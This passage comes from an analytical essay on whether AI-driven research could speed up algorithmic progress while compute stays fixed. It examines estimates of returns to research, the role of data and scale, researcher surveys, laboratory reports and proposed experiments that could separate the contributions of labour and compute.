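As a rough calculation, if the transformer's advantage grew 63% a year from 2017 to 2023, larger training runs alone increased it about 19-fold. That accounts for a little over a third of the doublings in the total 3,360-fold gain. Any estimate of r that attributes the whole gain to research would then be too high by about half, before any correction for research compute.

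The small-scale rate, though, is the wrong forecast for a laboratory whose compute stops growing. Such a laboratory could still do very large training runs, and a new architecture would immediately deliver its full advantage at that size. The laboratory would lose only the further gains from using the same architecture in larger runs.

The extrapolation is the weakest part of this work. According to Ho's review, the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 operations, so the figures for 2023 extend the trend by about five orders of magnitude. A small error in the slope would change the result greatly. Researchers have also spent years tuning large transformers, and nobody has done the same for large LSTMs. The finding that transformers gain more at larger scale is much better supported than the factor of 352.

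### Whether researchers needed large experiments

An innovation can benefit mostly large models and still be easy to discover with small ones. This distinction is crucial for a software-only acceleration because, if the best ideas look useless in small tests, AI researchers will need many large experiments to find them.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) describes how his team at the University of Chicago tried to sort past innovations by whether their benefits depend on compute. The team compared successive models in families such as GPT and LLaMA. They called an innovation compute-independent if it helped small models as well as large ones, and compute-dependent if it needed a lot of compute to show much benefit. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a stable range, is compute-independent because it already sped up the small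 networks of 2016. Multi-query attention, which saves memory when a model runs, is compute-dependent. The memory savings hardly mattered for the small models on which researchers first tested it in 2019, but they became important as models grew.

The team then tried several innovations on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Three compute-independent innovations together gave a gain of about 3.5 times, while multi-query attention gave no gain in training. For the transformer, Josephson uses published estimates of a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale. He attributes perhaps 99% of the total historical gain to compute-dependent innovations and concludes that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test.

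Gundlach and colleagues' experiments cast doubt on that conclusion. In very small models, with at most 29 million parameters, they found a 7.9-fold gain from transformers and later improvements combined. Researchers would hardly overlook a gain of that size, although the comparison slightly favours small experiments because it uses settings that researchers worked out later. The transformer's benefit clearly grows with scale, but that doesn't mean researchers needed near-frontier experiments to find it. Josephson's team also tested only one size of model and classified innovations partly from the literature, so their results can't show at what scale each benefit first became visible.

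Under American export controls, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, whereas Meta used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for its largest Llama 3.1 model. Josephson points out that DeepSeek's most effective innovations were compute-dependent, which he takes as evidence that such innovations matter most. DeepSeek's work also shows that a laboratory can develop them with far less compute than its largest competitors have.

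Josephson also answers Davidson's argument that algorithmic progress didn't slow when near-frontier experiments became scarcer. He says that "small" experiments at leading laboratories now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, enough to reveal many effects that depend on scale. This is plausible, but Josephson thereby concedes much of Davidson's point. If an experiment on a few hundred chips is large enough, a company that owns hundreds of thousands can run many of them at once, even if it never buys another chip. The reply supports the sceptics' case only if the next important ideas need larger experiments than the last ones did.

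AI researchers who rely on small tests could pursue some ideas that fail at larger scale and reject others that would have succeeded. Ho's review quotes an OpenAI researcher who helped to train GPT-4.5 as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Conversely, reasoning training might have been a waste of effort on a model as weak as GPT-2.

### Better data instead of better algorithms

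At tenfold progress a year, the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would have brought a millionfold gain in efficiency. Ho doubts that algorithms alone could have produced this gain, because the two models are not that different in design. He thinks better training data explain much of it.

Beren Millidge makes the strongest version of this argument in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*. Forecasters usually attribute any growth in capability that compute can't explain to "algorithmic progress", although much of it may come from better data. Companies used to train models on largely unfiltered web pages. They now filter and combine their sources carefully, pay specialist firms for new material and use existing models to write more.

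A 2026 experiment, introduced in OODA Loop's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared improvements in publicly known model designs from 2019 to 2025 with improvements in data. Improvements in data contributed more to pretraining progress. But the experiment used relatively small models, where Gundlach and colleagues would expect design improvements to have the least effect. It also covers only the period after the switch to transformers, so it doesn't show how the two compare over the whole history.

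Gundlach and colleagues put the contribution of data lower. They cite a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, although a tenfold gain was claimed for the best new one. Their account of progress leaves data out because the estimates are too uncertain. Ho thinks both data and scale matter but isn't sure that either, or the two together, explains the rates of progress he believes in.

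Some apparent savings from data appear only because part of the compute isn't counted. In distillation, a small model learns from the answers of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capability of the larger model BERT with only about 3% as much training compute. But BERT had to be trained first, so the two models together took about 103% of the original compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach a level that a larger model has already reached, which is less useful to a laboratory trying to go beyond that level.

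If data are the main source of progress, it is unclear whether a fixed stock of compute would be more or less of a constraint. AI systems could filter text, check solutions and build practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and Ho thinks such work might sustain a software-only acceleration. But generating text uses inference compute, and testing whether a new dataset is better usually requires training a model on it. Ho and Whitfill wrote in 2025 that a large role for data might make an acceleration less likely, though they allowed that AI systems might be good at improving data.

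After weighing the evidence on scale and data, Ho considers a software-only acceleration less likely than he did before, though he doesn't think the need for training compute rules it out. He puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year at about 15%, while Davidson gives 10% to 40% for a similar event.

Ho notes that in the year before his 2026 review, models became more capable without much growth in training compute. This counts against the view that progress comes almost entirely from larger training runs, and he thinks better data are the more likely explanation. But it doesn't separate the effect of labour from that of research compute, because laboratories could still add both staff and chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues' September 2026 survey of the evidence lists no study from that year that separates the two.

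## Researchers' judgements, laboratory measurements and experiments

Compute and staff have grown together for years, so history can't show what would happen if only one of them changed. Several forecasters have instead asked researchers to imagine it. The answers are guesses, but they come from people who regularly decide which experiments get compute.

### Working with a tenth of the compute

Ryan Greenblatt combined answers to some poll questions with his own guesses and estimated that researchers with a tenth of their compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly, once they had adapted. If the pace of research is proportional to compute raised to a fixed power, that power is about 0.4, because 10^0.4 is about 2.5. Greenblatt assumed that the powers of compute and labour add up to 1, which leaves 0.6 for labour.

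He estimated that hardware for AI research grows fourfold a year. Labour roughly doubles, but he counted this as a 1.6-fold increase to allow for the penalty on parallel work. Research effort then grows at

0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.6 = 0.84

or 2.3-fold a year, and compute accounts for two-thirds of that growth. If algorithmic efficiency rises 3.5-fold a year, the middle of his range, r is 1.5. Labour's part, (1−γ)r, is 0.9, just below the value of 1 that a software-only acceleration requires in the Cobb-Douglas case. (Greenblatt's first calculation favoured an acceleration. A reader pointed out that the result depended on measuring progress over exactly one year, and Greenblatt accepted the correction.)

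Other researchers, interviewed for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, expected to be 40% slower with a tenth of the compute, according to Forethought. Greenblatt's figure implies a larger slowdown of 60%. The next table applies Greenblatt's growth rates to a range of estimates.

| Pace with a tenth of the compute | Compute weight γ | r | (1−γ)r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of today's | 0.22 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
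| 50% | 0.30 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 33% | 0.48 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

Few people could say confidently whether they would work at 60% or 40% of their usual pace, yet whether the model predicts acceleration depends on which figure they give.

Two assumptions outside the poll matter even more. Greenblatt came to think that AI labour grows with roughly the square of algorithmic efficiency, because better algorithms make AI researchers more capable as well as more numerous. That doubles every figure in the last column, so all four rows pass the test. But the poll didn't measure labour's power. If the penalty for parallel work applies to all research effort and λ is 0.6, the two powers add up to only 0.6. Labour's power is then 0.2 instead of 0.6, and the 0.9 falls to about 0.4. Greenblatt gave a software-only singularity a roughly 50% chance of being feasible, which seems fair given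 how easily the result changes.

Asking researchers about less compute also can't determine σ. A 2.5-fold slowdown fits both a Cobb-Douglas function with a compute weight of 0.4 and complements with ρ = −0.4 and a weight of 0.29 equally well. In the second case, unlimited labour could raise research effort only about 22-fold. Asking the same people about ten times *more* compute would be more informative. They should expect to work 2.5 times as fast in the Cobb-Douglas case, but only 1.6 times as fast if the inputs are complements.

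Researchers' answers about how losing compute would affect their own work may understate how much a whole laboratory depends on it. A single researcher who loses 90% of their chips can still learn from colleagues' experiments, but if the whole laboratory loses 90%, colleagues can run far fewer experiments too.

### Working with far more labour

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports five researchers' estimates of the effect of the 900-fold increase in labour in Forethought's model, with 30 times as many researchers thinking 30 times as fast. They expected AI progress to become 2 to 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5. When they estimated separate sources of speed-up instead, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the mean was 14.

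Forethought doubles these figures to get the speed-up in software alone, because it attributes half of recent AI progress to software and assumes that compute stops growing. The mean of 5 then becomes a tenfold speed-up. That exceeds the ceiling of about 6 that the CES function gives with ρ = −0.4 and γ = 0.5. The lowest answer gives a fourfold speed-up, which is below the ceiling.

If the function is Cobb-Douglas, a tenfold speed-up from 900 times the labour implies an exponent on labour of 0.34. The full range of answers gives exponents between 0.20 and 0.54. With Forethought's median value for φ, 0.75, acceleration requires an exponent above 0.25, so the five people's answers fall on both sides of the threshold.

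The researchers interviewed named several things that could hold back such a laboratory, including compute for large experiments, the collection of real-world data and the time experiments take to run. Their answers did not settle how far many small experiments could replace a few large ones.

Forecasters were more cautious in a pilot survey by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute, which covered eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction. The median specialist gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. These figures are weak evidence about bottlenecks, because effective compute includes hardware and some forecasters might have given low numbers only because they expect automation to come later.

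### What a better researcher is worth

Smarter AI systems could ease a shortage of compute if they got more out of each experiment. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) therefore separates coding from "research taste", the ability to choose directions, select experiments and learn from the results. In this forecasting model, faster coding helps less and less as a laboratory runs short of compute for experiments. In the fastest simulations, however, improvements in taste alone are enough to make each doubling of AI capabilities quicker than the last. In other simulations, the acceleration fades until the laboratory gets more compute.

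The model assumes that a researcher three standard deviations above the median has about 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. At the same rate, an AI system nine standard deviations above the median would have about 50 times as much, although the model includes limits that eventually slow the gains. The forecasters checked the assumption for humans using a survey with 12 responses, which compared median researchers, those at the 90th percentile and the very best. The gain per standard deviation from the 90th percentile to the top was about the same as from the median to the top.

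This gives some support to Greenblatt's symmetry argument, because a sceptic has to assume that the benefits of better researchers run out at about today's level. But the evidence is only 12 opinions, and the forecasters don't put much weight on them. The best-known researchers also tend to get more chips and stronger colleagues, so some of the apparent effect of their taste may come from compute.

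One of the forecasters thinks the model overstates how much compute limits progress, because a laboratory with abundant AI labour could move into research that needs fewer experiments. Partly for this reason, he puts the chance that superintelligence follows within three years of fully automated coding at 60%, compared with the model's 43%. He also expects AI systems to speed up hardware production, so his higher estimate only partly reflects his view of research on fixed compute.

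### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each improvement in AI has to help research for progress to accelerate by itself. They measure improvement with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale. In their version of the acceleration test, the product of three factors has to be above 1.

They set the returns to research, r, at 1, which assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year. They use 6.5 for the response of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency, which is the slope they get from models' index scores against the logarithm of their training compute. Doubling the compute adds about 4.5 points, and a tenfold increase adds 15. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds as much as doubling compute, which may be wrong if new methods help large models more than small ones.

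The remaining factor, how much research effort rises with capabilities, must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort for each extra point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual value, Cunningham and colleagues start in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at that point, and use a later Anthropic survey in which staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the gain is 9% per point. To reach the threshold over the same period, research would have had to become about 12 times as productive.

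The fourfold figure is a weak basis for the calculation because it comes from the staff's own estimates, which Cunningham and colleagues think are very likely too high, and because it refers to a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. They also cite a 2026 METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point.

Staff who work four times as fast don't produce four times the research if they also need compute. If labour accounts for a third of research spending, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort only 1.6-fold in the Cobb-Douglas case, which is 3% per point, or a fifth of the threshold.

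A higher r would lower the threshold. If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold while research effort still triples, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. The 9% estimate would exceed that threshold. The 3% estimate would exceed the threshold only if r were above 5, so correcting for compute matters more here than the dispute over the speed of algorithmic progress.

Cunningham and colleagues expect the response of research effort to rise. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 improved research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because the early models could do almost no useful research. As AI systems take on more of the work, each improvement affects a larger share of it. But if compute and labour are complements, the response will eventually fall again as labour becomes abundant and experiments scarce. The 9% is an average over more than a year, so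 the value for the newest models could already be higher.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate the response from a laboratory's accounts. Older estimates, from 2023, imply that one extra point on the index is equivalent to having 15% to 30% more AI researchers of the previous quality. Multiplying this percentage by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers gives the increase in research effort. At 30%, the laboratory would reach the threshold if that share were about half. At 15%, it would fall just short even if it spent its entire research budget on AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues have almost no data on the actual share.

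### What laboratories report

OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold. This is direct evidence about how a laboratory weighs AI labour against experiments. A chip that runs an AI coder can't run an experiment at the same time. If OpenAI allocates its chips well, the extra AI labour must have been worth at least as much as the experiments it displaced.

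But without the starting share, we can't tell how much labour mattered. A hundredfold rise could be from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. OpenAI published the figure in its launch post for GPT-5.6, so it also served as advertising.

According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to rate the work. The figure does not measure how fast the research goes. If it corresponds to the share of tasks in Tadepalli's model, even unlimited AI labour on those tasks would only slightly more than double total research labour, because people still have to do the rest.

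Another Anthropic comparison addresses more directly whether thinking can replace experiments. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers in 64% of cases, up from 50% for the Claude models released in 2025. Better decisions save compute when they stop a laboratory from running useless experiments. The percentage doesn't show how much compute they saved, because a model could win most comparisons by choosing only slightly better experiments.

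Models' results on tests of research skills are mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but rarely solve complex debugging problems. Chan and colleagues also report that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. This weakness could waste scarce compute, since an unnoticed bug can ruin an entire training run.

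Gains for individuals also tend to look larger than gains for a whole company. In a small survey in late 2024, four researchers at leading laboratories estimated that AI had made their companies' overall progress only 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast. A shortage of compute could explain this gap, but so could slow human review or uneven use of the tools. The estimates are also too old to describe the systems of 2026.

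These companies have an interest in the answer because they sell the systems whose usefulness they are measuring, and investors finance much of their spending in the expectation of further progress. Some of Chan's co-authors work for OpenAI and Anthropic, but their paper proposes that governments consider requiring companies to report the data outsiders would need, including how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour.

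### Experiments that could separate the inputs

A laboratory could learn more by deliberately varying one input, but none appears to have published a randomised trial of this kind by October 2026. In September, Cunningham and colleagues still listed such a trial among the data they would like, and warned that it would be expensive. The closest completed trial is a 2025 study by Joel Becker and colleagues, in which experienced open-source programmers worked more slowly with AI tools from early 2025. The study varied AI assistance but not compute for experiments.

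Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve algorithms. This would measure the power of compute that Greenblatt had to guess. It would also avoid a weakness of Whitfill and Wu's regressions, in which compute and staff both followed steady trends.

Running the trial with several budget sizes could also provide evidence about σ. Suppose a tenfold budget cut makes research 2.5 times slower. A second tenfold cut would slow it by a further factor of 2.5 in the Cobb-Douglas case, but by a further factor of about 4 if the inputs are complements with ρ = −0.4.

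A trial that lasted a few months would mostly measure the short-run elasticity, because researchers wouldn't have had time to find methods that suited their new budgets. Teams would also have to keep their results to themselves, or those with small budgets could use the discoveries of those with large ones. If even the largest budget were far smaller than that of a frontier training run, the trial couldn't show whether near-frontier experiments are essential.

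Cunningham and colleagues would vary labour as well as compute, and they suggest replacing human labour with AI labour to make the trial cheaper. The trial would need to vary both inputs because duplicated work among researchers can look just like a shortage of compute. The next table compares the two explanations using an illustrative calculation with γ = 0.5. Every figure is a multiple of the original pace.

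| What the team receives | Duplicated work (ρ = 0, λ = 0.6) | Scarce compute (ρ = −0.4, λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times the labour | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 100 times the labour and 10 times the compute | 7.9 | 24 |

If the laboratory added only labour, it couldn't tell the two cases apart. If it also added compute, the pace would double in the first case and increase sixfold in the second.

The laboratory would have to count the chips that run the AI researchers separately from those that run their experiments. Even then, the results would apply only to the AI systems it used. If today's systems are poor at choosing experiments, a hundred copies may propose much the same bad ones, and more capable successors might do far better with the same compute.

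The cheapest proposal is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers could help to estimate the compute weight but would be of very little use for estimating σ, which hardly affects the gain when labour only doubles. Asking about ten times the researchers would be better. With γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, progress should then be 3.2 times as fast in the Cobb-Douglas case and 2.4 times as fast at ρ = −0.4.

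Ho and Whitfill also want to know how well findings from small training runs hold up in large ones. A laboratory could rank a set of new methods using small models, then rank them again using much larger models and compare the results. This would help measure x, the factor that describes how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs.

The laboratory would have to include methods that did badly in the small tests, or it would never discover which of them were good ideas. Testing at the frontier also requires enough compute for a frontier training run, as Ho and Whitfill acknowledge, so only a few companies could do it. Even a good result would apply only to the kinds of methods tested, because a new architecture might behave differently at scale.
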